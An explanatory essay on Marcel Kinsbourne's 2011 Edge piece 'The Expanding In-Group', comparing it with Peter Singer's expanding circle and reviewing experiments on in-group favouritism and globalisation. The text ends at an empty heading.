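# Marcel Kinsbourne's "The Expanding In-Group"

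## What the entry says and the question it answered

*The Expanding In-Group*, by Marcel Kinsbourne (2011), is a four-paragraph essay about what happens when people from different parts of the world mix. Kinsbourne, a neurologist, wrote it for Edge, a website on which the literary agent John Brockman put one large question a year to scientists and writers. His main claim is that migration, shared information and intermarriage are enlarging the group each person counts as "us", and that two benefits may follow. People should behave more generously towards a wider range of others, and the children of parents from dissimilar populations should, for genetic reasons, develop better mentally. The first benefit will remind some readers of the philosopher Peter Singer's "expanding circle", though Kinsbourne never mentions Singer.

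### The 2011 Edge question

Kinsbourne was answering Edge's 2011 question, *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested the question, and another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, advised on how to present it. The question drew on James Flynn's idea that some scientific concepts pass into ordinary language and make the people who use them smarter. Flynn, after whom the Flynn effect (the twentieth-century rise in average IQ scores) is named, called these concepts "shorthand abstractions". His examples include "market", "placebo" and "random sample".

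The important word is "shorthand", meaning a term that packs a chain of reasoning into a single unit, which a person can then use as one element in a longer thought. Someone who knows the word "placebo", for example, can hear that a friend's headache went away after a herbal tea and immediately ask whether any warm drink would have worked as well. Without the word, they would have to work out that expecting relief can itself bring relief, that a recovery after a treatment therefore proves little, and that only a comparison with a dummy treatment would settle the matter.

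Edge took "scientific" broadly enough to include concepts from philosophy, economics or law. The concept had to be a rigorous tool that could be summed up in a phrase and helped people understand many different things. The 165 contributors wrote about 115,000 words, or roughly 700 each. Kinsbourne wrote fewer than 400, which partly explains why he states so many of his claims without arguing for them.

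Kinsbourne (1931–2024) was best known for his work on attention and on the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres. Deborah Fein, in her obituary for the International Neuropsychological Society's *INS News* (2024), explains his model, in which each hemisphere drives attention towards the opposite side of space and the two interact continuously. In their encyclopedia entry *Kinsbourne, Marcel*, O'Toole and Radke (2018) also put attention first among his contributions.

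The essay lies outside that specialty. Edge's biographical page *Marcel Kinsbourne* lists research interests ranging from consciousness and imitation to attention deficit disorder and autism, but not the psychology of groups or population genetics, the two fields on which his argument depends. His standing as a neurologist therefore lends the argument little extra weight. He did have personal experience of the subject. Fein writes that he was eight when he and his parents fled Vienna for England, four days before the border closed to people escaping the Nazis. The essay mentions the "catastrophic consequences" of dividing people into insiders and outsiders, but not his own history.

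### In-groups and out-groups

A person's in-group is the people they count as "us", and their out-group is the people they count as "them". Suppose two hospital porters each ask a nurse to cover for them for ten minutes. She knows neither, but one works on her ward and the other works upstairs. If she agrees to cover only for the first because that porter is "one of ours", she is showing in-group favouritism, which means treating members of her own group better because they belong to it. If she agrees because the first porter covered for her last week, she is returning a favour rather than showing in-group favouritism.

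Psychologists have documented the tendency many times, and *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) describes it as widespread around the world. Psychologists are less sure why it happens. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, separate two explanations. People may care more about the welfare of their own group's members, or they may expect those members to behave better than outsiders. In the hospital, the nurse may like her own ward's porters more, or she may think they are more likely to repay her.

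Kinsbourne calls the whole pattern a "double standard". The name is fair because people with the same need who make the same request get different answers depending on whether they belong to the in-group.

### The argument, step by step

The essay's first paragraph describes the trend, the second its social benefit, the third its genetic benefit, and the fourth its possible drawbacks. The numbered steps below give the argument.

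1. People and information are spreading across the globe, and this is the great social change of the age.
2. The spread makes foreign cultures less mysterious and leads to more marriages between ethnic groups, both within countries and across borders. It also makes cultures more alike, which Kinsbourne regrets.
3. As people mix, each person comes to count more of the others as in-group.
4. A wider in-group brings friendly, supportive and altruistic behaviour to more people. If everybody counted everybody else as in-group, the double standard would disappear.
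5. Two developments suggest that this is already happening: people give more to foreign victims of natural disasters, and they adopt more children from abroad.
6. Intermarriage brings a separate, genetic benefit. The offspring of dissimilar parents show "hybrid vigor", meaning better growth or function, and in Kinsbourne's view this includes better mental development. It may have contributed to the Flynn effect, a rise of up to three IQ points a decade.
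7. Every major change can have unintended consequences, and unknown drawbacks could cancel these benefits or outweigh them.

After the second step, the argument splits into two independent parts. Steps 3 to 5 concern how people see one another. Step 6 concerns what children inherit, and it would work the same way even if the parents' neighbours still regarded each other as foreigners. A reader can therefore reject the genetics and still accept everything Kinsbourne writes about altruism, or the reverse.

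Kinsbourne gives step 3 the least support, although the whole social side of his argument depends on it. He writes that cultural differences are losing their mystery, and in the last paragraph he treats a "greater probability of in-group status" as something already under way, but he never explains how the first leads to the second. Familiarity may have this effect, since a person who has eaten, worked and argued with Koreans is less likely to think of Koreans as an undifferentiated "them". But people can also learn a good deal about a neighbouring group and dislike it all the more, and the essay doesn't discuss when familiarity leads to fellow feeling.

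The phrase about probability is the nearest Kinsbourne comes to defining his own concept. The in-group is expanding, in his sense, if the chance is rising that one person picked at random from the world's population counts another as "us". In the limiting case of step 4, that chance is 100 per cent for every pair, in both directions. The directions matter because a migrant may come to count the locals as "us" long before the locals count the migrant as "us". The average chance can also rise while some people's in-groups shrink, so a nationalist revival in one country would not by itself refute him.

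Kinsbourne is slightly more definite about the mechanism in step 4. He writes that more disaster giving is possible because donors identify more with the recipients. To identify with a group, in this sense, is to see oneself as a member of it and to take its members' fortunes as partly one's own. This explanation puts him on the "caring" side of the distinction that Everett and colleagues draw. His example fits, because a donor who sends money to earthquake survivors on another continent can hardly expect them to pay it back. But he can't safely infer this cause from the giving, because richer donors, better television pictures and easier ways to pay would all raise donations too, without changing whom anyone counts as "us".

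The second paragraph also shifts slightly, from catastrophe, which presumably means persecution and war, to a promise of more kindness. Helping people more is different from harming them less. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports that most studies of in-group favouritism measure cooperation, in which one person gives something up to benefit another, or mix cooperation with competition. These studies therefore leave it unclear whether people are also more willing to compete with outsiders than with insiders. Kinsbourne could be right that a wider in-group would increase donations without having shown anything about the catastrophes.

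### What Kinsbourne asserts and what he hedges

The essay is more cautious than it sounds in summary. Kinsbourne calls the prospect of a single worldwide in-group "Utopian" and remote. He writes that the effect on altruism "may already" be visible in disaster giving, and that intermarriage "may already" have contributed to the Flynn effect. In the last paragraph he goes further, conceding that there is "no knowing" whether the drawbacks will exceed the benefits. Taken at face value, that means he claims the changes he describes have two good effects, but not that they are good on balance.

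Kinsbourne makes other claims without hedging. He says that intermarriage is increasing, that an expanded in-group would expand altruistic behaviour, and that the rise in international adoption "indicates" that the barriers of prejudice are weakening. In one sentence, he describes hybrid vigour as experimentally well established and extends it to mental development, and from this he concludes that intermarriage "promises" cognitive benefits.

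Kinsbourne thus tends to hedge about whether an effect has already shown up, but mostly not about whether it exists. A sceptical reader would want the opposite, since their doubts will begin with the causes. The claim about intelligence is an example. Mingroni had proposed hybrid vigour as an explanation of the Flynn effect in 2007, and *Heterosis Doesn't Cause the Flynn Effect* (Woodley, 2011) argued against it nine months after the essay appeared. Kinsbourne doesn't name Mingroni or anyone else, and he cites no studies. The only figure in the text is the three IQ points.

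### An odd answer to the question

Kinsbourne answered Edge's request for a tool by describing a trend. A concept like "random sample" is a tool because it prompts people who hear a poll result to ask how the pollsters chose whom to question. "The expanding in-group" names a change that Kinsbourne believes is happening to everybody, and he offers no method for readers to widen their own in-group, or even notice where it ends. In his foreword to *This Will Make You Smarter*, the book of the answers, the columnist David Brooks observes that some entries describe patterns in the world while most are about how people think. Kinsbourne's entry is one of those that describe a pattern.

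A reader could easily turn the idea of an expanding in-group into a tool by asking, before deciding how much a stranger's trouble matters, whether the answer would change if the stranger came from the reader's own town. That question would be a good shorthand abstraction, but the entry doesn't include it. The genetic half of the entry can't be used in a comparable way, because if intermarriage does produce cleverer children, it will do so whether or not their parents know about hybrid vigour.

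Kinsbourne also promises cognitive benefits but partly describes social ones. In the first paragraph he writes that global mixing may improve "cognitive skills" from two perspectives, and he lists the expanding in-group as the first. But under that heading he describes friendliness, support and altruism, which are ways of behaving. In the last paragraph he separates the two, attributing "social" benefits to the wider in-group and "cognitive" ones to intermarriage. One could defend the opening by arguing that a double standard is a fault of judgement as well as of conduct, so a person who drops it thinks better in at least one respect. Kinsbourne does not make that argument, and the likelier explanation may be that he began with cognition because the question was about it.

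The cognitive claim therefore rests entirely on the genetic half, which fits awkwardly with the question. The question was built on Flynn's suggestion that people's thinking had improved over the generations partly because they had acquired better concepts, in the form of shorthand abstractions. Kinsbourne answered by suggesting that part of the rise in measured intelligence came from the mixing of gene pools. Both explanations can be true, but only Flynn's gives anyone a reason to collect concepts.

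### Reprint and reception

Brockman included the essay in *This Will Make You Smarter*, the book made from the 2011 answers. Perlego's table of contents for the e-book lists "The Expanding In-Group" directly before "Contingent Superorganisms". Popova (2012) counts 151 contributors in a review published on the book's release day, 14 February 2012. That is slightly fewer than the number on the website, so the book omits some of the original contributors, though not Kinsbourne.

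Nobody seems to have discussed his contribution at any length, although the question itself drew plenty of press attention. The cuttings that Edge gathered include Brooks in the *New York Times* on emergence, the way a whole can have properties its parts lack, and a mixed martial arts writer on "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term that another contributor had proposed. Popova quotes or describes eight or nine of the answers, but not Kinsbourne's. Web searches for the title, phrases from the text, and the author's name together with the topic found no substantial response either, though they could easily have missed a forum thread. The format can't have helped. In *the favorite scientific concepts of 164 thinkers*, Vice said it was reposting some of the answers on its own site partly because Edge had no place for readers to comment.

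## How the expanding in-group differs from Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that people have gradually taken more and more others into account, from the family outwards to all of humanity and, he hopes, to animals. Kinsbourne also expects concern to spread outwards, but they differ most over the cause. Kinsbourne thinks people help strangers once they see those strangers as "us". Singer thinks that people who have to justify themselves to others, and who reason consistently, will stop treating "she is one of us" as a good enough reason to help one person rather than another.

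### Singer's argument

Singer's book was a reply to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who had suggested in 1975 that scientists might take over ethics from philosophers. Singer accepts much of Wilson's account of where altruism came from, but denies that it can settle how anyone should act. On this account, natural selection favoured animals that helped their relatives, returned favours and, to a lesser extent, supported their group. None of these tendencies would lead anyone to help a stranger on another continent.

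The next step depends on language. A dog can growl at one visitor and wag her tail at another without explaining why, but people can ask one another for reasons. Singer imagines someone who takes the nuts another member of the tribe has gathered and forbids anyone to take hers. The tribe won't accept "because it benefits me" as a reason, so she might say that good warriors deserve a larger share. That may be a self-serving excuse, but it commits her to giving other good warriors the same share, and to taking less herself when her fighting declines.

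Singer argues that this demand for reasons, followed through, leads to equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, no matter whose they are. To apply it, a person imagines living the lives of everyone affected and asks which outcome they would prefer overall. If Singer has to choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father, his father's disappointment may outweigh his friends' regrets and his own missed dinner combined. In 1981 he thought rival principles failed. Someone who says "never lie, whatever the consequences" is either expressing a preference, which deserves no more weight than anyone else's, or appealing to moral truths independent of anyone's interests, which Singer found too mysterious to accept.

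So far the argument covers only one tribe, and reasons that satisfy a whole tribe can be terrible for its neighbours. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone that praises a man for killing seven enemies and adds that he brought sorrow to no one on earth. Singer extends the argument by appealing to consistency. Someone who accepts that "it benefits my village" doesn't justify wronging the next village must also accept that "it benefits my society" doesn't justify wronging the next society, because the two claims have the same form. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people may step onto intending to go a few metres and then find hard to leave.

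Singer thinks the same reasoning leads people to extend moral concern beyond their own species to all sentient beings, meaning those able to suffer or enjoy. In his view, a mouse's pain matters as much as a similar human pain, although mice and humans need not get the same treatment, since humans have interests in education and future plans that mice lack. Trees fall outside the circle because imagining oneself as a tree "yields a perfect blank".

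Progress along this route has been uneven. France once confiscated any land or goods that foreigners owned there when they died. The revolutionary assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, but the Code Napoléon soon limited the exemption to foreigners whose countries treated the French equally well. France dropped that condition in 1819.

### Reason and identification

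Singer recognizes the mechanism Kinsbourne relies on, people's identification with their groups, but he counts it among the evolved tendencies that ethics has to get beyond. He describes patriotism as a flattering name for group selfishness. Kinsbourne is closer to Edward Westermarck, an earlier writer on the origins of morality, who thought sympathy had spread as communities grew from the village to the nation and then the world.

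Singer allows that Westermarck may be partly right. But he doubts that feeling alone could sustain generosity to strangers, because natural selection should have removed a trait that puts people at a disadvantage and brings them nothing in return. He thinks concern for strangers persists because it comes with the ability to reason, which is too useful to lose. A defender of Kinsbourne could similarly argue that the ability to bond with a group is useful, and that an occasional tendency to bond with too large a group might come with it.

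Singer's best evidence, voluntary blood donation in Britain, doesn't settle which account is right. More than a million people a year gave blood there unpaid and without learning who received it, and fewer than 2 per cent of the donors in one large survey gave self-interested reasons for starting. That is good evidence of altruism towards strangers, but the blood went to patients in Britain, so the donors may have been moved by fellow feeling for other Britons.

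Both writers point to the same social change. In his preface to the 2011 edition, Singer wonders how instant worldwide communication will affect the circle. He connects this question with Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism, which found that mobility and public discussion were putting racist attitudes under pressure. For Myrdal, contact matters because other people question a person's values and expose the contradictions in them, while for Kinsbourne it matters because foreign cultures lose their mystery. Suppose that locals and newcomers in a town eat together every week but never discuss how the town treats newcomers. Kinsbourne would expect the locals' in-group to grow, but Singer's mechanism would have little effect without that discussion.

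The ideas also have different limits. Kinsbourne's in-group stops at "everyone alive", which presumably means every living person, since he is writing about nations and ethnic groups. His ideal is mutual, whereas Singer's circle needs only one party who can reason, so it can include a mouse, which cannot reciprocate. Singer's circle covers all those whose welfare our actions can affect, which seems to include people not yet born. The philosopher Jeff Sebo gives a recent version of the impartial view in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He argues that beings who might be harmed or benefited deserve some consideration, and he applies this to insects and possibly to AI systems.

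Kinsbourne forecasts that in-groups will expand, but he never writes that anyone ought to widen theirs. If in-groups shrank, he would simply be wrong. Singer also sees a direction in the history of ethics, but he argues for a duty as well, and he insists that facts about how people came to behave a certain way can't justify that behavior. A worldwide loss of interest in foreigners would count against his account of history without removing the duty. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer reports that most of his students already seem to include all humanity when they say what people ought to do, although many don't act accordingly. It is hard to say whether such students have a wide in-group in Kinsbourne's sense.

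If everyone counted everyone else as "us", the two views would largely agree about how to treat human beings. Until then, even a larger in-group has a boundary, and people outside it still get less because they are outside. Singer denies that membership matters in itself, but he does not want parents to treat their children like strangers. Families usually look after children better than an impersonal bureaucracy would, so encouraging family ties can serve everyone's interests. Singer (2004) discusses the issue under the heading "The Impartial Justification of Partiality". For Singer, favouritism is justified only if it does good overall, counting outsiders' interests. Kinsbourne sets no such test for in-group favouritism, and only hopes that it will cover more people.

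### One hundred dollars and two disasters

Suppose a donor has $100, and floods have destroyed the water pumps in two towns. A new pump costs $100 and would serve a whole town. The donor identifies with the 100 victims in the first town but not with the 1,000 in the second. All the victims need water equally badly.

Equal consideration of interests implies that she should pay for the second town's pump, which would meet ten times as many similar needs. Under identification, her choice depends on how much less she cares about outsiders. Suppose an outsider's need moves her one-twentieth as much as an insider's. The second town then counts for 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 against the first town's 100, so she gives to the first. She will do the same whenever an outsider counts for less than a tenth of an insider.

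| Her in-group | Equal consideration of interests | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Before it grows | 100 against 1,000: second town | 100 against 50: first town |
| After it grows to include the second town | 100 against 1,000: second town | 100 against 1,000: second town |
| After it grows, but not to include the second town | 100 against 1,000: second town | 100 against 50: first town |

When her in-group grows to include the people who need help, the money goes to the same place under both views. But if she marries into a Korean family and the second town is in Peru, her in-group has expanded and the Peruvians are no better off. For Singer, she has the same obligation in every row, and the growth of her in-group affects only how likely she is to meet it. He would also ask why she stops at $100, since he thinks people should keep giving until their sacrifice begins to match the good it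 does.

The number of people affected matters here only because one pump serves everybody. If the $100 bought ten $10 blankets instead, it would help ten people in either town, and equal consideration would give her no reason to prefer the larger disaster. Identification would still lead her to favour the first town until her in-group grew.

The table also makes identification look better than it is, because it is based on the assumption that the donor's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims. Singer points out that specific people arouse sympathy more easily than large groups do, which is why governments will spend millions on rescuing one trapped miner when the same money, spent on traffic signals, would save more lives. A donor whose in-group widened to include both towns would no longer favour one as her own, but she might still give to the town whose crying child she saw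 on the news rather than choose impartially.

### Whether humanity can be an in-group

Kinsbourne's in-group could logically expand to include everyone, even though an "us" seems to need a "them". A person can count everybody as "us", just as a club can admit every applicant and still be a club.

The psychological difficulty is more serious. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, restates the optimal distinctiveness theory she first proposed in 1991, which holds that people need both to belong and to be different. They look for a group to join when they feel isolated, and for a way to stand out when they feel lost in a huge or vague group. They settle in groups that meet both needs, so relatively small, distinctive groups hold loyalty best. Brewer also thinks that group boundaries are useful because members who help only fellow members run less risk of getting no help in return,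 but a group of several billion offers no such protection.

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport considered whether humanity could be an in-group. According to Brewer, he concluded that people can have "concentric loyalties" to family, nation and humankind at once. She adds that this works only if people don't see the interests of the smaller groups as conflicting. The $100 donation doesn't meet that condition, because $100 buys only one pump. The donor can be loyal to both humanity and the first town, but if Brewer is right, the smaller loyalty will usually be stronger. Allport's answer makes a universal in-group possible, but the double standard that Kinsbourne hoped to eliminate could persist within it.

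Allport also held that attachment to one's own group doesn't require hostility to others. Brewer supports him with a study she and Donald Campbell did of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all the groups rated themselves above the others for qualities such as honesty and friendliness, but how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from outsiders. Since people can prefer their own group without persecuting anyone, the catastrophes Kinsbourne has in mind might end long before everyone is in everyone's in-group.

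Brewer is less encouraging about mixing. She writes that when groups despise each other and keep the peace by staying apart, the prospect of close contact or integration can be enough to provoke hatred. Cooperation can also blur the boundaries that people's sense of belonging depends on. On this theory, the cultural homogenisation that Kinsbourne regrets might make some people more anxious to find differences.

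The philosopher Richard Rorty suggests a solution to the problem of size. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argues that people create solidarity by learning to see strangers as "one of us", and that novels and journalism about particular people's suffering do more for this than moral theory. He supposes that the Danes and Italians who hid Jews from the Nazis would usually have described them as fellow Jutlanders or fellow parents, and less often as fellow human beings. If his guess is right, in-groups can expand through many small, overlapping ties without anyone having to feel much for humanity as a whole, and that would be enough for the gradual expansion Kinsbourne describes.

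In "Justice as a Larger Loyalty" (1997), Rorty goes further and questions the contrast between reason and identification. He suggests that what people call a conflict between loyalty and justice may be a conflict between loyalty to a smaller group and loyalty to a larger one. When strangers reason their way to an agreement, they are also forming a community. This is an attractive account of how moral change happens, but it gives the people in the second town no claim on the donor until somebody gets her to see them as "us", whereas Singer thinks they already have one.

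### Objections to Singer

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason can only serve desires that people already have. If he was right, the donor could follow every step of Singer's argument and still keep her $100. Singer replies that people dislike inconsistency, so those who give impartial reasons in public will feel some pressure to act on them. He admits that this pressure is often weak, because people can escape the discomfort by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject, and because the desire to look after oneself and one's family is older and often stronger. By his figures, 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood.

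Singer's own success in persuading people may owe a good deal to feeling. The New York Review of Books says that he "acts on our emotions", and that his calm style heightens the effect. In his most famous example, he asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a small child is about to drown. He presents one particular child before he introduces any principle, much as Rorty would have recommended.

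Singer has also given up part of his 1981 argument. In the 2011 afterword, he concedes that someone can be impartial without accepting that we ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible. A person who thinks it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save several lives including their own, is not favouring anybody. Singer therefore turns to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that there are objective truths about what people have reason to do. This may be a better foundation, but it does not explain why someone who sees a duty would act on it, since Singer grants that a person may fully acknowledge such a reason and remain unmoved by it.

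The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), disputes the history instead, arguing that people who see steady moral progress count the beings that have entered the circle and overlook those that have left. Ancient Greek states took the wishes of gods and oracles seriously, many societies held snakes sacred, and medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them.

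Much of this list reflects changed beliefs about facts. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that nobody is humane for no longer setting mousetraps in a house they believe has no mice. Likewise, people who stop sacrificing to Pan because they no longer believe in him haven't decided that his interests don't matter. The animals are harder to explain this way, because cows can suffer whether or not their owners think they are holy, and they receive little consideration on modern factory farms.

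If the history of moral expansion is selective, that would weaken Kinsbourne's forecast more than Singer's claim about duty. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that inclusive moral attitudes tend to develop where people are fairly secure, and that exclusion returns when they feel threatened by disease or hostile outsiders. Singer can accept this and still hold that frightened people have the same duties as safe ones. Kinsbourne only makes a forecast, so he would also need a reason to think the world will stay safe enough for in-groups to keep growing.

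## What experiments show about widening the in-group

The social half of Kinsbourne's argument holds only if contact with the wider world widens people's in-groups and wider in-groups make people more helpful. Researchers have run experiments on both, and the evidence about helping is stronger. People treat someone better once they see that person as "us", and an experimenter can sometimes create that perception in a few minutes. It is much less clear that migration and global communication have the same effect on whole populations.

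### Favouritism from trivial labels

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to discover what makes people favour their own group. As Dunham explains in *Mere Membership* (2018), Tajfel planned to start with groups so meaningless that nobody would favour their own, then add possible causes one at a time until favouritism appeared. He never needed to add any, because the boys in his experiments favoured their own group even when the groups were meaningless.

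Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments* describes the first test, in which 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated numbers of dots. The experimenters privately told each boy that his estimates put him in a particular group, such as the "overestimators", but they had assigned the groups at random. In a second test, they supposedly grouped 48 boys by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

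Each boy then divided money between two other boys, never himself, knowing only which group each belonged to. He chose one pair of payments from a list. In one list, the options ran from 7 points for a fellow member and 1 for an outsider up to 19 for the member and 25 for the outsider. A boy who wanted the most for his group, or the most for everybody, would choose 19 and 25. He would choose 7 and 1 if he cared most about putting his group ahead of the other, though this gave his fellow member 12 fewer points.

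Tajfel et al. report in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971) that the boys paid little attention to the joint total. They tried to get more for their own group, but the clearest influence on their choices was the wish to make the gap between the two groups as large as possible, even when that meant giving something up. Tajfel and Turner stress in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) that the groups had no conflicting interests and no history of hostility.

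The result has held up fairly well. Dunham lists dozens of effects of belonging to such "minimal" groups, including greater empathy for a fellow member's pain. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) used the method with people well beyond the usual Western students. They found favouritism in every country, to varying degrees, according to *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas.

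These results partly support Kinsbourne's argument and partly weaken it. If a shared taste for Klee is enough to make strangers "us", then people don't need a common ancestry or a long shared history to bring foreigners into their in-group. But people who form groups this easily can also form new ones to replace any division that globalisation wears away. The boys who chose 7 and 1 also didn't show the kind of altruism he had in mind.

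### Manchester United, Liverpool and a plain shirt

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that this flexibility could be used to change who benefits from in-group favouritism. In their approach, called recategorisation, members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group that includes both. In a 1997 experiment, Dovidio and colleagues found that students were more willing to help another student hand out questionnaires when the two groups had met under a common identity.

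Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005), in *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, tested the idea with a staged accident. They recruited 45 male students at Lancaster University who supported Manchester United, without revealing that they wanted only United fans. Each student answered questions about supporting United and then set off for another building to watch a video. On the way he saw a jogger slip on a grass bank, clutch his ankle and shout in pain. The jogger wore a United shirt, a plain sports shirt or a shirt of United's great rivals, Liverpool. Hidden observers recorded whether the student stopped to help.

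The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 other United fans. This time they said they were studying what people get out of being football fans, and asked about that instead. The table leaves out the 13 students who didn't notice the accident.

| The jogger's shirt | Helped, after questions about United | Helped, after questions about football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
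| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

When the students were thinking of themselves as football fans, they helped the Liverpool supporter almost as often as a supporter of their own team, though nobody had argued that Liverpool supporters deserved help. The man in the plain shirt had hurt his ankle just as badly, but like the Peruvian town whose donor marries into a Korean family, he was no more likely to get help.

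The numbers are small, however, and the most important comparison has the weakest support. Levine and colleagues tested the differences between shirts within each experiment, and in both they found that a victim wearing United's shirt got more help than one in a plain shirt. But if recategorisation works, the Liverpool supporter should also get more help in the second experiment than in the first. He did, with 7 in 10 students helping him rather than 3 in 10. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 18 per cent if the questions made no difference. The researchers also did not assign students to the two experiments at random. They acknowledge that the second group may have been less devoted to United from the start, though they think the questions and the staged accident better explain the weaker attachment they measured.

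Even if the effect is real, it appeared only a few minutes after people answered a questionnaire. Kinsbourne's argument depends on people continuing to see one another as "us" without a recent reminder.

### Disaster victims and compatriots

Helping someone with a sprained ankle differs from Kinsbourne's own example, which was giving to foreign victims of natural disasters. In *Identity, Place, and Bystander Intervention* (2004), Mark Levine and Kirstien Thompson asked British students how willing they would be to help after disasters in Europe and South America. Students prompted to think of themselves as European rather than British were more willing to help the European victims, but no more willing to help the South American ones. Kinsbourne's explanation of disaster giving therefore has some experimental support, although the students only said what they would do.

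Nationality still commonly divides in-group from out-group. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people each make 12 decisions, with a different partner each time. The participant had ten units of money, mostly hypothetical, and chose how many to give to the partner. The partner received double that amount and faced the same choice. In some decisions the participant knew that the partner was a compatriot, in others that the partner was from a particular foreign country, and in the rest the participant knew nothing about the partner's nationality.

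People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. Participants seemed to be favouring their own rather than punishing outsiders, as in the first experiment, where the injured Liverpool supporter got about as much help as the man in the plain shirt. But Romano and colleagues point out that their game was a poor test of hostility, since nobody could pay to harm a foreigner.

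Canada and Australia, where more than a fifth of residents were born abroad, scored 0.40 and 0.34 for national favouritism, well above the average. If mixing wears down favouritism, one might expect countries with many immigrants to show less of it. But the two scores are imprecise because each country had fewer than 400 participants, and Romano and colleagues found little real variation between countries. Individuals within a country differed far more, and people with more education showed somewhat less favouritism.

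idw's *People like to share* (2026) reports on a 25-nation study, led by psychologists at the University of Cologne, in which people shared more with nations whose culture and national stereotype resembled their own. The growing similarity between cultures that Kinsbourne regrets may therefore help people count foreigners as "us".

### Ten tokens in six countries

In *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested whether people who are more involved with the wider world are also more generous towards it. They recruited 1,145 people in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each participant received ten tokens, each worth about 50 US cents in local purchasing power, and divided them among three accounts.

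Participants kept the tokens they put in their personal account. The researchers doubled those in the local account and shared the total among four people from the same area. They tripled those in the world account and shared the total among 12 people: the same four and two groups of four from other, unnamed countries.

| Account | Giver's return on one token | Total return to the others | Each person's payoff if everyone gives all ten |
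|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Local | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 |
| World | 0.25 | 2.75 | 30 |

A selfish player keeps everything, whatever the others do. If 11 people each put their ten tokens in the world account and the twelfth keeps hers, the 110 tokens in the account triple to 330. Everyone receives 27.5, and she ends up with 37.5 because she kept her ten. But if all 12 reason as she does, they finish with ten tokens each, when they could have had 30 by contributing everything.

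The choice between the local and world accounts comes closer to measuring an in-group. Moving one token from local to world takes a quarter of a token from the giver and each of her three neighbours, and gives a quarter to each of the eight foreigners. Someone who cares about her neighbours as much as herself should therefore move the token if she cares about each foreigner more than half as much as each neighbour.

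Buchan and colleagues ranked the six countries by how globalised they were and by how much their participants cooperated at the world level. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. They differed only in the order of two countries in adjacent positions, and agreement that close would happen by chance about once in 120 tries. The researchers also scored individuals on how often they used things like email and whether they used them to reach people locally, nationally or abroad. In their statistical model, the chance of giving at least half the tokens to the world account was 0.77 at the most globalised extreme and 0.17 at the least globalised.

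The gap is impressive, but the researchers measured globalisation rather than assigning it. People who already feel warmly about foreigners may look for foreign contacts, in which case the wide in-group came first. Countries also differ in other ways. Cooperation tends to rise with a country's income per person (the correlation is about 0.62), and six countries are too few to separate the effect of income from that of globalisation.

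The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber makes a broader objection in Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation* (2009), calling the results "minuscule evidence" on whether humanity is getting better at living together. He grants that they are at least some evidence, and he doesn't want critics merely to adjust the game until it gives a different result. He would rather see researchers combine experiments with surveys and ethnography. This seems fair, since dividing five dollars' worth of tokens among anonymous strangers has little in common with deciding whether to admit refugees.

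A reader, Colin Holbrook, commented that the researchers had conflated global trade with an interest in the rest of the world, so that a well-connected campaigner against globalisation would count as highly globalised. Buchan and Grimalda (2011) later examined these separately in *Reducing Social Distance* and found that economic involvement had the least effect on cooperation, while social, cultural and political involvement had strong effects. This fits Kinsbourne's argument, which is about culture and marriage rather than trade.

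### People who identify with the world

The game alone can't show that the globalised players had wider in-groups, since they might just have been more generous. In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018) therefore looked at a questionnaire the players filled in afterwards. It asked how attached they felt to their local community, their country and "the world as a whole", and how far they defined themselves as members of each.

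More connected people identified more with the world, and those who identified more with the world gave more to the world account, which is the sequence Kinsbourne describes. But the correlation between connectedness and world identity was only 0.19, so one accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. In every country, people felt less attached to the world than to their nation or local community. People who lived among relatively many immigrants identified with the world no more than anyone else did, which counts against Kinsbourne's theory because it begins with migration.

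Identifying with the world doesn't seem to make people less generous to their neighbours. The players also had a round with no world account, in which they could only keep their tokens or share them locally. Those who identified most with the world gave about 1.3 more tokens out of ten in that round than those who identified with it least. Strong national identity was associated with giving about 1.3 fewer, after controlling for the players' other attachments. If the in-groups of people who identified with the world had expanded, they still included the local community.

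People with a strong world identity gave more to the world account partly because they expected others to give more. These higher expectations accounted for about 40 per cent of the link between world identity and giving. Kinsbourne attributes generosity to caring about one's own group, but some of the generosity here came from people trusting that others would give too, though they tended to overestimate how much others would give.

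### From teammates to strangers

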